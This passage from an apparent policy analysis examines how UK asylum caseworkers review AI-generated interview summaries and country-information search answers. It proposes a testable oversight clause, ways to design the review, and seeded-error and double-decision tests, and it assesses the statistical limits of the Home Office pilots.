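Article 34 of the Asylum Procedures Regulation requires the authority's individual examination to take into account the applicant's relevant statements and documents, their personal circumstances, and precise and up-to-date country information. A summary may help someone find the applicant's statements, but it isn't on this list and can't replace the statements themselves.

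The Regulation also ranks the records of an interview. The authority must record the interview and put either a transcript or a thorough report of its main elements on the file. The applicant normally has a chance to correct mistakes before the decision, and the authority asks the applicant to confirm that the text is right. If the applicant refuses, the authority can still decide the claim, but it must first put the reasons for the refusal on the file. If doubt remains about what the applicant said, the audio recording prevails. A drafter could add that the transcript or report prevails over an AI summary. This rule would settle a disagreement between the two documents, but only if someone noticed it.

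An applicant usually has no opportunity to notice an omission from the summary, because it is an internal working paper. The bus driver might check all 54 pages of his transcript and confirm they are correct, while his caseworker worked from one page that he never saw. If the office instead used software to draft the official report, he would normally be entitled to hear everything in it and object that the policeman's phone call was missing. But the office need not ask for his comments if a recording or transcript can be evidence on appeal, and he might then discover the omission only after a refusal.

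The simplest rule is that every reviewer must read everything, and the Home Office gives its caseworkers this instruction. But an inspector can't easily tell whether someone has read a document or only opened it, let alone compared it with the summary. A rule is easier to test if it requires reviewers to produce evidence of their reading, such as page references or a corrected summary.

### Freedom to disagree, and reasons

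All these rules assume that the official can reject the software's output, and Article 14 expressly requires this. But the Polish clerks hardly ever rejected it when they had to give reasons only for disagreeing, and the Allegheny hotline staff needed a supervisor's permission to reject a "mandatory" investigation. The Article 14 requirement concerns what the system's design allows, so it doesn't rule out either practice. A drafter who wants officials to use their power to reject the output should require as much effort for agreeing as for disagreeing.

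The most detailed instructions come from a case about airline passengers, *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), which the CJEU decided in June 2022. EU countries compare passengers' booking data with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. In 2018 and 2019, officials who checked the matches found that at least five in six people identified were false positives.

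The judges accepted the system only on strict conditions. An official must review each match individually before the authorities take any measure against the passenger. Member states must give officials clear, precise and objective criteria for this review. Officials must document the review, and their conclusion takes precedence over the software's. The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human involvement.

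The ruling concerns passenger data, so it doesn't directly bind an asylum office using other tools, but its requirement for review criteria would improve most asylum rules. For a dialect report, the criteria could require the caseworker to check where the applicant's parents came from, how long the applicant lived in the region and how often the software is wrong about that dialect, so that she isn't only deciding whether to trust a percentage. Criteria are harder to write for a summary, since nobody can list in advance the facts it might omit. They would have to describe what to search for in the transcript, such as every person the applicant is afraid of.

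Under the Asylum Procedures Regulation, a rejection must state its reasons in fact and in law. Canada's Directive requires a meaningful explanation to the client when a department denies a benefit or service, at least at the higher impact levels. These duties help applicants challenge a refusal, but meeting them doesn't prove that the caseworker looked beyond the software's output. The letter refusing the bus driver would have contained good reasons in fact and in law, all based on the summary. The reasons would have to refer to the transcript to expose the omission.

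### When only a person may refuse

Both of these duties to give reasons treat refusals more strictly than grants. Some governments go further and adopt a favourable-only rule, under which a machine may approve an application but only a person may refuse it. The argument for the rule is that the government bears the consequences when software wrongly approves someone, but an applicant who is wrongly refused may lose a great deal and should at least have had a person consider their case.

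Canada's triage of visitor visa applications is the best-known example. Software sorts the applications by risk. According to the immigration department, it can find that a routine applicant meets the eligibility conditions, but an officer still checks for security and criminal concerns before issuing the visa. The software can't refuse an application or recommend a refusal. If it doesn't find an applicant eligible, an officer assesses their eligibility.

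Finland applies a milder version to public administration generally. Since 2023, its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to automate decisions that need no individual judgment, using rules that people have written in advance. These can include some refusals, but the person must normally be able to ask an official to review the decision free of charge. The law drops that condition when the decision grants the person's request.

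The main objection is that applicants whom the software doesn't approve reach the officer already marked as harder cases. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a visa and 850 of them qualify. The software approves 600, all correctly. Officers receive the other 400, of whom 250 qualify. About 63% of the applicants in the officers' queue therefore qualify, compared with 85% of the whole group.

An officer who expects more refusals in this queue is right about the queue as a whole, but she can easily be unfair to an individual. For example, the software might not have approved a student because he had never travelled abroad. If the officer counts both his lack of travel and the missing automatic approval against him, she is counting the same fact twice. If she works only on this queue for years, she may also forget what an ordinary strong application looks like.

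If the office only hid the software's result from her, she would still know that every file on her desk had failed to get automatic approval. The office could prevent this by also sending her, unmarked, a random 200 of the 600 applications that the software was ready to approve. Her queue would then contain 600 files, 450 of them from qualified applicants, and she could no longer infer from a file's presence on her desk that it had failed to get automatic approval. Those 200 applicants would wait longer for an answer.

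Delay is itself a burden on applicants. Das and colleagues compared the government's impact assessment of the visa triage with applicants' discussions on Reddit and concluded that the assessment didn't adequately capture the effects of waiting and uncertainty. A favourable-only rule prevents an automatic refusal, but an applicant can still lose a university place or miss a funeral because the software prioritised someone else's application.

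Fully automatic grants of asylum are unlikely to be lawful or wise. Claims depend on credibility and contain a lot of sensitive data, and the EU Regulation requires an individual examination of each one. A mistaken grant can also matter, since the Refugee Convention excludes people who have committed certain serious crimes. A weaker form of the rule, which lets officials speed up likely grants while still deciding each claim themselves, is more practical. For example, the Regulation allows authorities to prioritise claims that are likely to succeed, and Britain has skipped some interviews when the papers already supported a grant.

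The favourable-only rule does not address faulty summaries. An office could follow it and still refuse the bus driver because of the missing phone call.

### A clause that an inspector can test

The one-line version of the requirement is "A human makes the final decision on every asylum claim." A version that an inspector could test might read as follows.

1. These rules apply to every software output that a caseworker sees or that affects how the office handles a claim, including summaries, search answers, estimates, scores and routes. They apply to pilots on live claims, and whether or not the software counts as AI.
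2. A named caseworker decides each claim. She must have completed training in asylum law and in the known errors of each tool that the office has used on the claim.
3. Before refusing a claim, the caseworker must read every interview transcript and all the applicant's written evidence, and correct any summary against them. She must open the source behind any search answer on which she relies.
4. The caseworker may disregard any output without a manager's approval, and need not give more reasons for disregarding it than for accepting it. Her targets must allow the time that paragraph 3 takes.
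5. A refusal must list every person or group that the applicant fears, and every reason the applicant gives for that fear, with page references to the transcript.
6. Software may bring a claim forward for an early grant. It may not refuse a claim or recommend a refusal. An official must examine the evidence and confirm any route that removes a safeguard before the route takes effect.
7. Before first use, and after any change of model or prompt, the office must test whether caseworkers following these rules find known errors. If they miss more than a limit that the office published before the test, it must suspend the tool.

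The first paragraph uses Canada's wide scope because a rule that covered only recommendations would not apply to ACS or APS. The wide scope also prevents an office from avoiding the rule by calling its tool a spreadsheet. An inspector can check compliance by comparing the outputs in a sample of files with the office's list of tools.

Paragraph 2 joins the two kinds of competence that EU law keeps in separate texts. Naming the caseworker risks making her the convenient person to blame when the tool fails. This is partly why paragraph 4 makes her managers responsible for giving her time and leaving her free to disagree. An inspector can check the training records and compare the targets with the time caseworkers need to read an average-length transcript.

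The comparison in paragraph 3 leaves a corrected summary on the file. A summary without corrections may be accurate or may never have been checked, so the inspector still needs to compare some of these summaries with the transcript. Paragraph 3 also covers second interviews and written replies, which an interview summary may leave out.

Paragraph 5 helps the bus driver most. To complete the list, his caseworker has to look through the transcript for everyone he fears, and the policeman is mentioned on page 41. If she lists only the moneylender, anyone with the transcript can show that the list is wrong without knowing what she was thinking or how long she had the document open. A hurried caseworker could copy the list from the summary and search for matching pages, but an inspector or the applicant's lawyer could still find that a name was missing.

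The sixth paragraph keeps the practical part of the favourable-only rule and adds an intervention point for routing. In the girl's case, an official would have to look at the evidence of her age before sending her to the adult unit. The objection about harder cases still partly applies, because a caseworker may guess why a claim was not brought forward early. The office can reduce this effect by mixing some of the promising claims into the ordinary queue.

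Without paragraph 7, the other paragraphs might produce good records of a review that doesn't catch errors. The duty to suspend the tool follows OMB, which requires agencies to discontinue high-impact AI that lacks the minimum safeguards. Publishing the limit first prevents the office from choosing a lenient one after seeing the results.

A government could object that this clause removes much of the tool's benefit. In the Home Office pilot, the summary saved about 23 minutes of reading. If a full comparison used up that saving on every refusal, and half of all claims were refused, the average saving would fall to less than 12 minutes a claim. The Home Office could keep more of the saving by using summaries mainly to remind caseworkers of transcripts they have already read, which was one of the original reasons for the tool.

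Limiting paragraph 3 to refusals also makes the clause narrower than the Home Office's current instruction, which covers every decision. It makes a grant quicker to write than a refusal, so a caseworker who is behind on her targets might grant a doubtful claim to save an hour. A drafter worried about this could apply the paragraph to every decision and accept that the summary will save almost no reading time, or keep it for refusals and have someone check a random sample of grants against the transcripts.

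## Setting up the caseworker's review

A rule can require a caseworker to compare the summary with the transcript, but whether she does so when two decisions are due that afternoon depends on how her office has set up the task. The order in which she sees the documents, the effort of tracing a sentence to its source, and her manager's reaction when she takes longer than planned all matter.

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), argues that catching a system's errors depends on three things: whether anyone could detect the error, whether the particular person reviewing it can, and whether she has an effective way to intervene. It warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

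The evidence for particular measures is mostly indirect. The Home Office pilot compared caseworkers with and without a summary, so it can't show what effect a different kind of summary or a different reading order would have had. The field studies of hotline staff and job centre clerks help in assessing some measures. For others, the argument depends on working out which errors the measure could expose.

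### What the caseworker sees first

If a caseworker reads the AI summary first, she looks for the same story when she reads the transcript. The office can instead have her read the transcript or conduct the interview, write a few lines about the claim, and only then open the summary. If her notes and the summary differ, she has a reason to re-examine the claim.

The Home Office has not chosen between these orders. Caseworkers in the pilot said the summary worked as a refresher, which suggests they already knew the claim when they read it. But they also said it oriented them to the basis of the claim, which suggests they did not. In a survey after the first phase, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, though only 26 people answered.

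In most British asylum units, the interviewer usually decides the claim too, so she has heard the applicant before there is a transcript to summarise. In Tuckett's survey, 77% of caseworkers called combining the two roles an efficient way to make decisions. After the interview, the interviewer could spend five minutes listing everyone the applicant fears, and why. That would leave 18 of the 23 minutes that the summary saved in the pilot. A colleague who took over the file would then have a second account of the claim, written without the software. If the bus driver's interviewer had listed the policeman, it would have been easy to see that the summary left him out.

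Without such a note, a caseworker who inherits a file has to read the whole transcript first to form her own view. The summary then saves her little reading time, although it may help when she returns to the case weeks later.

The Allegheny hotline staff had heard the caller as well as seen the score, which may be why they noticed many scores that were too low. But a first impression can also mislead. The Dutch police officers trusted recommendations that agreed with their intuition, and a caseworker who has written "not credible" in her notes may defend that judgment by dismissing an accurate summary because it makes the applicant sound consistent. The first note should therefore record what the applicant claimed, and the caseworker should judge credibility later.

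The same order would help with facial age estimates and would add very little work. If an officer writes down her own estimate before she sees the software's, she can't have copied it, and anyone who reads the file later can see whether she changed her mind after seeing it.

### From a sentence to its source

In the pilot, Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) did not give caseworkers references to the transcript. The designers left them out to keep the tool technically simple, and the Home Office said it could revisit the choice. Some caseworkers said they had saved little time because the references were missing. Among users of the summaries that had passed the specialists' check, 23% were not fully confident in the information. Without a page number, a caseworker who doubts a sentence has to either search a transcript that can run to 50 pages or more, losing the time the tool was supposed to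 save, or leave the doubt unresolved.

It is unclear whether the version now in use has references. The evaluation recommended that the department address the tool's limitations before a full rollout. The minister, Norris, answered questions about ACS the day after it began operating. He described it in almost the same words as the evaluation and did not mention references. The Home Office says it regularly evaluates its AI tools and plans to publish updated results, according to UA.News, citing a Guardian report.

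With references, a caseworker can quickly check what a summary contains. If a summary makes 20 statements and each takes half a minute to check, she needs ten minutes, which is less than half the time saved in the pilot. She would find a wrong date or an invented event, and perhaps see how the applicant used the word "uncle".

The caseworker would not find an omission by following the summary's references. Every sentence about the bus driver's moneylender would lead to a real passage in the transcript, and after checking them all she would trust the summary more than before. To expose omissions, the references would also have to run from the transcript to the summary. The software could mark every passage the summary drew on. Page 41 would then be unmarked, and the caseworker would know to read the unmarked passages most carefully. This suggestion is untested, and a language model can attach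 a statement to the wrong passage, so the office would have to check the markings before relying on them.

### Making her open the full record

The Home Office limited what Asylum Policy Search (APS) could do, to protect caseworkers' autonomy and avoid over-reliance. It designed APS so that a caseworker can't decide a claim from the tool's answer alone and has to go to the full country document.

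Users noticed the limits of APS, and three-quarters of those who answered the pilot survey said further development, such as adding more sources, could make it more useful. Only 54% said they would keep using it, and some saw no advantage over searching the country notes themselves. Staff who find a tool too limited may also switch to one with fewer restrictions. Even so, caseworkers with APS saved an average of 37 minutes a case, so an office can require staff to consult the source and still save a good deal of time.

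It is less clear whether the limits reduced over-reliance. The Home Office interviewed ten users, and the first interviews suggested that they were not relying on the tool, but people are poor judges of their own reliance. A caseworker may also open a country note without reading it. The reference takes her to the passage that supports the answer, but a warning that two sources disagree may be three pages further on. The link could instead open the note at the start of the relevant section. She would spend a few more minutes reading, but she might see the warning.

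The Home Office says that caseworkers can't decide a claim using ACS alone, but it has not described any design feature that directs them to the transcript. They must read all the evidence, and Norris points out that the department's quality assessors check whether they have considered every document "submitted in support of a claim". But the Home Office produces the transcript itself, so an assessor could take that phrase to mean only documents such as the applicant's letters and medical reports, and not check whether the caseworker had read the whole transcript.

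### The effort of disagreeing

IPIC, the Home Office's immigration enforcement tool, shows how a form can discourage review. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, calls the tool opaque. Documents that Privacy International obtained reportedly show that officials have to explain their decision only when they reject a recommendation.

Suppose an official receives 20 recommendations a day, doubts six of them, and needs five minutes to explain each rejection. Rejecting all six would take her half an hour longer than accepting them. She will probably still reject a plainly absurd recommendation. The ones she lets through will be those where she was only fairly sure something was wrong.

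The Polish job centres had the same rule and hardly any overrides, although the clerks had other reasons to follow the software. A department can also defend asking officials for reasons when they override a tool. Kentucky judges overrode risk scores more often in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants, and written reasons would make such a pattern easier to notice.

Requiring a reason in both directions keeps this benefit. If each reason took two minutes, 20 of them would take 40 minutes a day, ten more than under the lopsided rule. The larger problem is that officials will start pasting stock phrases. The form can make this harder by requiring one fact from the file that isn't in the recommendation, whichever way the official decides.

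The design of the tool can discourage disagreement too. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a tool for deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits in a Dutch city. Developers coded its rules from the benefits law, and legal experts checked them. Caseworkers use Avola's answer and then make their own determination. Rejecting the answer could easily look like rejecting the law, even if the caseworker only disagrees about a fact, such as whether two people share a household. In workshops and interviews, city staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups identified hazards that included wrongly denied benefits and people's inability to contest such decisions.

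An office might try to control this risk by having quality staff check only the decisions that depart from the tool's answer, but this gives managers a distorted picture. Suppose the tool is wrong in 60 of 1,000 cases. Caseworkers correct 20 of these errors and accept the other 40. They also override the tool in 30 cases where it was right. The quality staff check the 50 departures, find 30 mistakes, and report that caseworkers who override the tool are usually wrong. Nobody checks the 950 agreements, which contain 40 mistakes. A manager who responded by discouraging overrides would probably lose some of the 20 good corrections. Checking 25 departures and 25 agreements would take no longer. So small a sample might contain only one of the 40 accepted errors, but caseworkers would know that decisions agreeing with the tool could also be checked.

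A summary has no accept or reject button, so the caseworker's effort goes into correcting it. The department set up an inbox where caseworkers can report problems with APS, and Norris said it was working out the same approach for ACS. A caseworker who finds an omission therefore has to stop, write an email and probably explain herself, which is more work than if she had found nothing. If she could correct the summary on screen and the software sent her correction to the people who maintain the tool, reporting an error would take no extra time.

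### A second reader

In the ACS pilot, technical specialists, who advise caseworkers and check their work, screened every summary and removed the faulty ones before caseworkers saw them.

This safeguard no longer seems to be in place. In April 2026, an MP asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris cited the duty to read all the evidence, the regular quality checks and the planned feedback arrangements, but named no check on summaries before caseworkers use them. If the pilot's 9% error rate still applied, a caseworker deciding 100 claims a year would receive about nine faulty summaries and would be the first person able to notice the errors.

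The likely reason is staff time. To check a summary for omissions, a specialist has to read the transcript, which took caseworkers in the comparison group about 72 minutes. The office would therefore use about 72 minutes of a specialist's time to save 23 minutes of a caseworker's. The Home Office's published saving covers only the caseworkers' reading, so the pilot may well have used more staff time than it saved.

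Checking one summary in ten would take about seven minutes per claim on average and leave 16 of the 23 minutes. It would miss most faulty summaries, but the office could choose which ones to check. It could sensibly start with refusals on inherited files, because the person deciding never met the applicant and a mistake could send the applicant back to danger.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who use a system to do a task from people who oversee it. In their medical example, a radiologist reads a brain scan with the help of AI, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a safety officer watches for changes in the software's performance. The British caseworker does the first two jobs at once. She uses the summary to work faster and is also the main safeguard against its errors, so any time she spends checking it reduces the time it saves her.

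A second reader helps only if he is good at the task and doesn't start from the same summary as the caseworker. Neither condition is certain to be met in the British units. Tuckett found that several units were not doing the regular checks on their specialists' work, and that only 38% of the checks on decisions that were done had a satisfactory result. The caseworker may also read less carefully if she expects someone else to catch her mistakes. An office can reduce this risk by not telling her which files the second reader will see.

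### Who keeps the saved time

These measures all take time, and managers decide how much time a caseworker has. Tuckett's survey asked caseworkers what senior managers prioritised in their work. Of the 252 who answered, 211 (84%) said quantity and five said quality. Senior managers told the inspectors that both mattered equally, but they had raised productivity targets in July 2025, when no core unit was meeting its quality targets. In the survey, 86% of caseworkers said the targets were not at the right level, and about a quarter said they regularly met them.

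By July 2025, APS had also reached every unit. Tuckett does not connect the two events, and the higher targets may have had other causes. But every office with such a tool has to choose how to use the time it saves. A caseworker who decides five claims a week would save nearly two hours with ACS. She can spend that time checking the summaries, or her manager can expect her to put it towards a sixth claim. If her target is based on saving the full 23 minutes on each claim, checking the summaries properly will put her behind.

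A Home Office assurance team that reviewed asylum interviews in autumn 2024 found caseworkers asking applicants to limit their answers and failing to explore important facts, with time pressure given as the reason. Caseworkers who cut an applicant's answers short to meet a two-hour limit are unlikely to spend long on a transcript they believe they already understand.

The tools may not save everyone time. Of the 137 caseworkers who expressed a view, 40% said AI tools had made them more productive, and 28% disagreed. The question also covered unapproved tools, and very few caseworkers had used ACS by then, so the result is weak evidence about ACS. But a target based on the average time saved would be hardest to meet for caseworkers the tool doesn't help.

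An office that wants caseworkers to do the review can base its targets on how long a claim takes with checking included. It would then give up part of the time the tool saves, perhaps half. It would have to accept this before buying the tool, because otherwise the business case will include every minute saved as extra output.

### Training people who soon leave

To review a summary, a caseworker has to know how language models fail and understand enough asylum law to see which missing facts would matter. Without the legal knowledge, she could read about the policeman's phone call and take it for a minor detail.

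On the first kind, Alsherif and Deen criticise the department for relying on "AI for all", a general course that all its staff had to take in 2025. The criticism is a little unfair, because Norris also said that caseworkers had received comprehensive training on APS before its launch. He did not describe its content or say whether anyone had tested what staff learned. He confirmed that APS had no standard operating procedure. He gave his answer two weeks before ACS began operating and did not mention any training for it.

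Further general warnings would probably achieve little, since an explicit warning made no visible difference in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Practice on real mistakes is more promising, though unproven in this setting. The department could use the summaries that its specialists removed from the pilot. Once applicants' details had been changed, new caseworkers could compare these summaries with the transcripts and try to find the mistakes.

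Caseworkers are less likely to have the second kind of knowledge. The department recruited more than 800 caseworkers in 2023 without testing them for the skills the job requires, such as analysing evidence. In Tuckett's survey, 60% said their training had not equipped them to write refusals effectively, and 44% had received no mentoring. More than 80% found semi-scripted interview guides helpful, especially where their training had left gaps. A caseworker who needs a script to know what to ask will probably welcome a summary of what the answers amounted to, but she is also the least able to identify what is missing from it.

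The annual attrition rate of 42% makes this worse. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 caseworkers left, typically after about 11 months in the role, which is little time to learn which mistakes a tool tends to make. Caseworkers may also never find out that they missed a mistake, because after the Home Office replaced its casework system, it could no longer send units the outcomes of appeals. It did not expect to fix this until the end of 2025. The people who might have passed on what they had learned are leaving too, and some new caseworkers had inexperienced mentors.

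The training would be cheap. Half a day for each of 882 replacements comes to 441 working days, or about two people's work for a year. Keeping experienced caseworkers would improve the review more, but would cost more and take longer. After a retention allowance was introduced in 2022, attrition fell from 46% to 26% in the first year, but it had risen to 33% by April 2024. The allowance's effect is unknown because the department didn't conduct detailed exit interviews.

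### Power to act on a doubt

If the bus driver's caseworker does read page 41, she still won't learn from the transcript who the police officer was, how he got the number or whether anything happened afterwards. She can't simply decide the claim the other way, so she has to be able to ask the applicant, which may mean another interview.

Tuckett's inspectors found units that had banned continuation interviews, which caseworkers arrange when the first interview runs out of time. They also reported an expectation that no more than 15% of interviews should lead to any kind of further interview. The Home Office denies there was a target and says it monitors the figure only to plan capacity. A caseworker in a unit with a ban might still get a further interview on other grounds, such as the poor quality of the first. But to resolve a doubt that only she had, she would be asking for something her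 managers were trying to keep rare.

She may also be worried about her own job. At the time of the inspection, 311 caseworkers in the core units were on performance management plans, and some of their managers said they had felt pressure to put people on them. Many of these caseworkers may well have needed closer supervision, given how the department had recruited them. But for someone on a plan, accepting the summary is safer than reopening a claim that looks finished. Staff also told inspectors that managers dismissed or ignored their concerns about stress and targets. People who expect that response are less likely to report that a new tool leaves things out.

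Giving a caseworker real authority means the office must hold some extra interviews, each requiring an interpreter and two or three hours of staff time. Without them, the same question may reach a tribunal a year later and take far more time. Working relations can also differ a lot within one department. The inspectors found that managers and staff understood each other better in Stoke than in other units, although all worked under the same national targets.

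### Drafting with a chatbot

The last weakness is the use of AI tools outside the official design. Some staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT improperly in interviews and decision letters, and 15% of the caseworkers in Tuckett's survey had used an unofficial AI tool. The department may have caused some of the confusion by rolling out Copilot, which caseworkers are not allowed to use in asylum interviews or decisions, at about the same time as APS. Managers blamed this overlap for caseworkers' poor awareness of APS.

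Writing a refusal is a form of review. A caseworker who has to explain in her own words why the police would protect the applicant may realise that she doesn't know, and go back to the transcript. If a chatbot writes that paragraph, it will sound confident whether or not the evidence supports it, and she loses that chance to notice the gap. She also has a second machine-written text to check, with no extra time to do it.

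A chatbot can also give the caseworker false reassurance. If she pastes the transcript into ChatGPT and asks for another summary, it may agree with the ACS version because both models tend to drop the same passing remarks, and she might mistake this for a second opinion. The official tools have fixed sources or a fixed task, but an unapproved chatbot may answer a question about a country from anything in its training data.

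The department could block these chatbots on work computers, which would be cheap and would probably stop most casual use, but caseworkers could still use them on personal phones. Those who had turned to a chatbot because they could not meet their targets would still be behind, and their quickest way to catch up using an approved tool would be to rely on the ACS summary without checking it.

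## Measuring whether the review catches errors

An office can give its caseworkers time, training and the power to disagree, and still not know whether they notice faulty outputs. The figure most offices have available is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the official's decision matches the tool's output. This rate does not show whether staff are rubber-stamping outputs, as critics tend to conclude when it is high, or thinking for themselves, as a department can claim when it is lower.

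### Why the agreement rate is a poor measure

Suppose a tool recommends a grant or a refusal in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100. Officials in each of two offices override it 50 times in total, so both offices have an agreement rate of 95%. In Office A, all 50 overrides correct an error. In Office B, only 5 do, and the other 45 replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision.

| | Tool alone | Office A | Office B |
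|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong outputs followed | 100 | 50 | 95 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 50 | 140 |

Office B would have made 40 fewer mistakes if the software had decided alone. Counting overrides could not show this, because Office A has the same number of overrides.

Two other rates separate the offices. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that officials follow, which is 50% in Office A and 95% in Office B. The under-reliance rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject, which is zero in Office A and 5% (45 out of 900) in Office B. Both are conditional rates: each counts only the outputs of one kind, wrong or correct. Together with the tool's own error rate, they give the share of decisions that end up wrong:

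wrong decisions = (tool's error rate × over-reliance rate) + (tool's success rate × under-reliance rate)

For Office B, this is (0.10 × 0.95) + (0.90 × 0.05) = 0.14, or 140 in 1,000.

The formula also gives the number of correct outputs officials can reject before the review adds more errors than it removes. If officials correct half of this tool's 100 errors, they can reject up to 50 of its 900 correct outputs, about 1 in 18. If the tool were wrong in only 20 cases and officials still corrected half, they could reject only 10 of 980, about 1 in 98. Officials reviewing a more accurate tool therefore need to be better at telling its errors from its correct outputs.

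To calculate either rate, someone has to know which outputs were wrong. Researchers could find this out for the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County because they could recalculate the scores that the database fault had corrupted. It is much harder to tell whether a recommendation to refuse asylum is wrong, but anyone with the transcript can check a summary against it.

The definitions need some adapting because a summary offers nothing to accept or reject. Over-reliance becomes the share of materially faulty summaries whose fault reaches the decision. Omitting a police officer's threat would be a material fault, but getting the date of an undisputed bus journey wrong would not. Under-reliance is the share of sound summaries that the caseworker sets aside or introduces errors into while trying to correct them. The result will mostly be lost time. The Home Office tells caseworkers to read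 all the evidence however good the summary is, so a manager who wants to save time might mistake following this rule for under-reliance.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that a tester places in a tool's output to see whether the reviewer finds it. For Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS), the tester would take transcripts from closed claims, change the identifying details and have two experienced people agree on an accurate summary of each. The tester would then add errors to some of the summaries. Caseworkers would work through the whole set under their normal targets, without knowing which summaries had been altered. The tester would count the errors they corrected, the errors that reached a draft decision, and the accurate statements they changed without good reason.

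Testers should plant several kinds of error. They might invent a second arrest, swap two dates, attribute a threat to the wrong brother, or delete a phone call. Caseworkers who catch every invented fact may still miss most deletions, and an average detection rate would hide this. The test should use closed claims, because an error planted in a live claim could send someone back to danger.

Small tests can be misleading. If caseworkers catch all 20 seeded errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, or one in seven, by the usual statistical standard. Reviewers with that miss rate have a 0.86 chance of catching each error, so they have about a 5% chance of catching all 20 (0.86 to the power of 20). Ruling out a miss rate above 5% takes a test with at least 59 errors, all caught, and ruling out one above 1% takes at least 299. If caseworkers catch 16 of 20, the true miss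 rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

These figures also assume that each error is an independent test of the review. If one caseworker receives all twenty errors, the result measures her performance rather than her unit's. Testing only the three keenest volunteers would be little better.

How often errors occur in the test also matters. If every second summary contains a mistake, caseworkers will soon expect one and read differently from how they read at work. If only one in ten does, which is closer to the pilot's rate, 59 seeded errors require 590 summaries. At the 49 minutes per transcript implied by the pilot, that is about 480 hours of reading, or a little over a day for each of sixty caseworkers. ACS would save the same amount of time on roughly 1,250 claims if the pilot's estimate of 23 minutes is right, so a national office could easily spare the hours.

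People who know they are being tested usually take more care, so the results would be a best case. An office that failed to meet its own limit under these conditions could hardly argue that its caseworkers do better in their everyday work.

### Deciding the same claim twice

Seeded errors measure whether a caseworker notices a fault. In a blind double decision, two caseworkers decide the same claim separately, one with the tool's summary and one without, and neither knows what the other decided. Comparing their decisions measures whether the tool changes the result.

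Caseworkers disagree even without software, so the tester needs a baseline. Suppose two people disagree on 18 of 100 claims when neither has a summary, and on 24 of another 100 when one of them has one. The summary might have caused the six extra disagreements, but with so few claims, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

A sharper test varies the summary. The tester gives 80 caseworkers the bus driver's full transcript. Forty also get a summary that mentions the policeman's call, and the other 40 get the summary that omits it. If everyone reads the transcript properly, the two groups should grant protection about equally often. If 30 of the first 40 grant it and only 12 of the others do, the omission has changed the result for nearly half of the caseworkers, even if the rules require them to read everything. This is the closest an office can come to directly testing whether a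 summary is advisory or decisive. One transcript is not enough, because page 41 might be unusually easy or hard to notice, but a dozen would give a fair idea.

The Home Office has published no test of either kind. It has published an evaluation of its 2024 pilots and released some figures from checks on the summaries now in use.

### What the 2024 pilot could detect

The pilot of ACS ran in two asylum units for two eight-week periods. In May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers had the tool and 15 did not, according to the Home Office. In September and October, 45 had it and 15 did not. Across both periods, caseworkers with the tool logged 334 cases and those without it logged 95. That is about three cases per caseworker in each period, which seems few for eight weeks, so caseworkers may not have logged all their work.

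To judge quality, assessors reviewed a "dip-sample" of decisions from both groups and found that a similar proportion met the standard. The Home Office did not publish the proportions or the sample size. It wrote in its summary of findings that the tools "did not appear" to affect decision quality, but in its conclusion it wrote, without that qualification, "The tool did not impact on decision quality".

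The pilot could not support the stronger wording. Even if assessors had reviewed every logged case, 334 in one group and 95 in the other, the comparison would have reliably detected only a gap of about 16 percentage points or more. ("Reliably" means a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result when about half of all decisions meet the standard.) If the tool had cut the share of satisfactory decisions from 52% to 42%, or raised it by the same amount, the pilot would probably have missed the change. With 50 decisions from each group, the smallest reliably detectable gap would have been about 28 points.

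The harm one could reasonably expect is smaller than that. If specialists had not removed the faulty 9% of summaries, and every faulty summary had led to an unsatisfactory decision, the share of satisfactory decisions would have fallen by about 5 points, because nearly half of those decisions would have been unsatisfactory anyway. Detecting a 5-point fall takes about 1,570 reviewed decisions in each group, so the pilot was too small to detect even this worst case.

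There is even less evidence on whether the summary influences users. It comes from interviews with 11 ACS users. They told the Home Office that the summary had not influenced them and could not have, because it "does not replace any stage in the process". That reason is about procedure and does not show how they read the transcript. In the survey after the first period, only 42% said the summary contained the right amount of information, although 65% wanted to keep using it. The survey after the second period drew six replies, which the department sensibly left out.

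The department also looked for differences in outcomes and found no significant difference for the most common nationality, but it acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test other groups properly. A tool that worked worse for, say, Eritrean women interviewed through a Tigrinya interpreter could have passed this check.

Asylum Policy Search (APS), which answers questions about country information, had a separate pilot in two other units, where 50 users logged 270 cases and a comparison group of 30 logged 214. These groups were better balanced, but reviewing every case would still have detected only gaps of about 13 percentage points or more. Users logged about five cases each and the comparison group about seven, although one would expect a tool that saves 37 minutes a case to let users complete more. Differences in logging or in the mix of work could explain this, but the Home Office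 does not discuss it.

Nobody has published an error rate for APS. In the pilot, 79% of users who answered a survey were confident that APS's answers represented the country notes accurately and 5% were not, but these figures measure users' trust rather than accuracy. Open Rights Group found no quality check on the text that APS generates, and the department has not released the results of its specialists' testing.

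The government was still citing the pilot's figures in April 2026, when an MP asked about benchmarking, validation and error rates for the asylum tools. Norris, then the minister, replied with the numbers of logged cases, the 9% and the share of users who lacked full confidence, and added that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had agreed the methods. The logged cases recorded how long people took, so they can't show whether the tools were accurate. Eight days later, Norris was asked how the department had assessed accuracy at the design stage and how it was monitoring accuracy. He cited the pilots again, along with user acceptance testing, in which future users try out software to see whether it does what they need.

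Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) had objected a month earlier that there was no adequate assessment of the tools' effect on the quality of decisions. The Home Office's evaluation had recommended a full assessment after deployment. If the updated evaluations the department has promised repeat the pilot's design with more people, they will give a better estimate of the time saved but may still not include a miss rate.

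### The dispute over reading time

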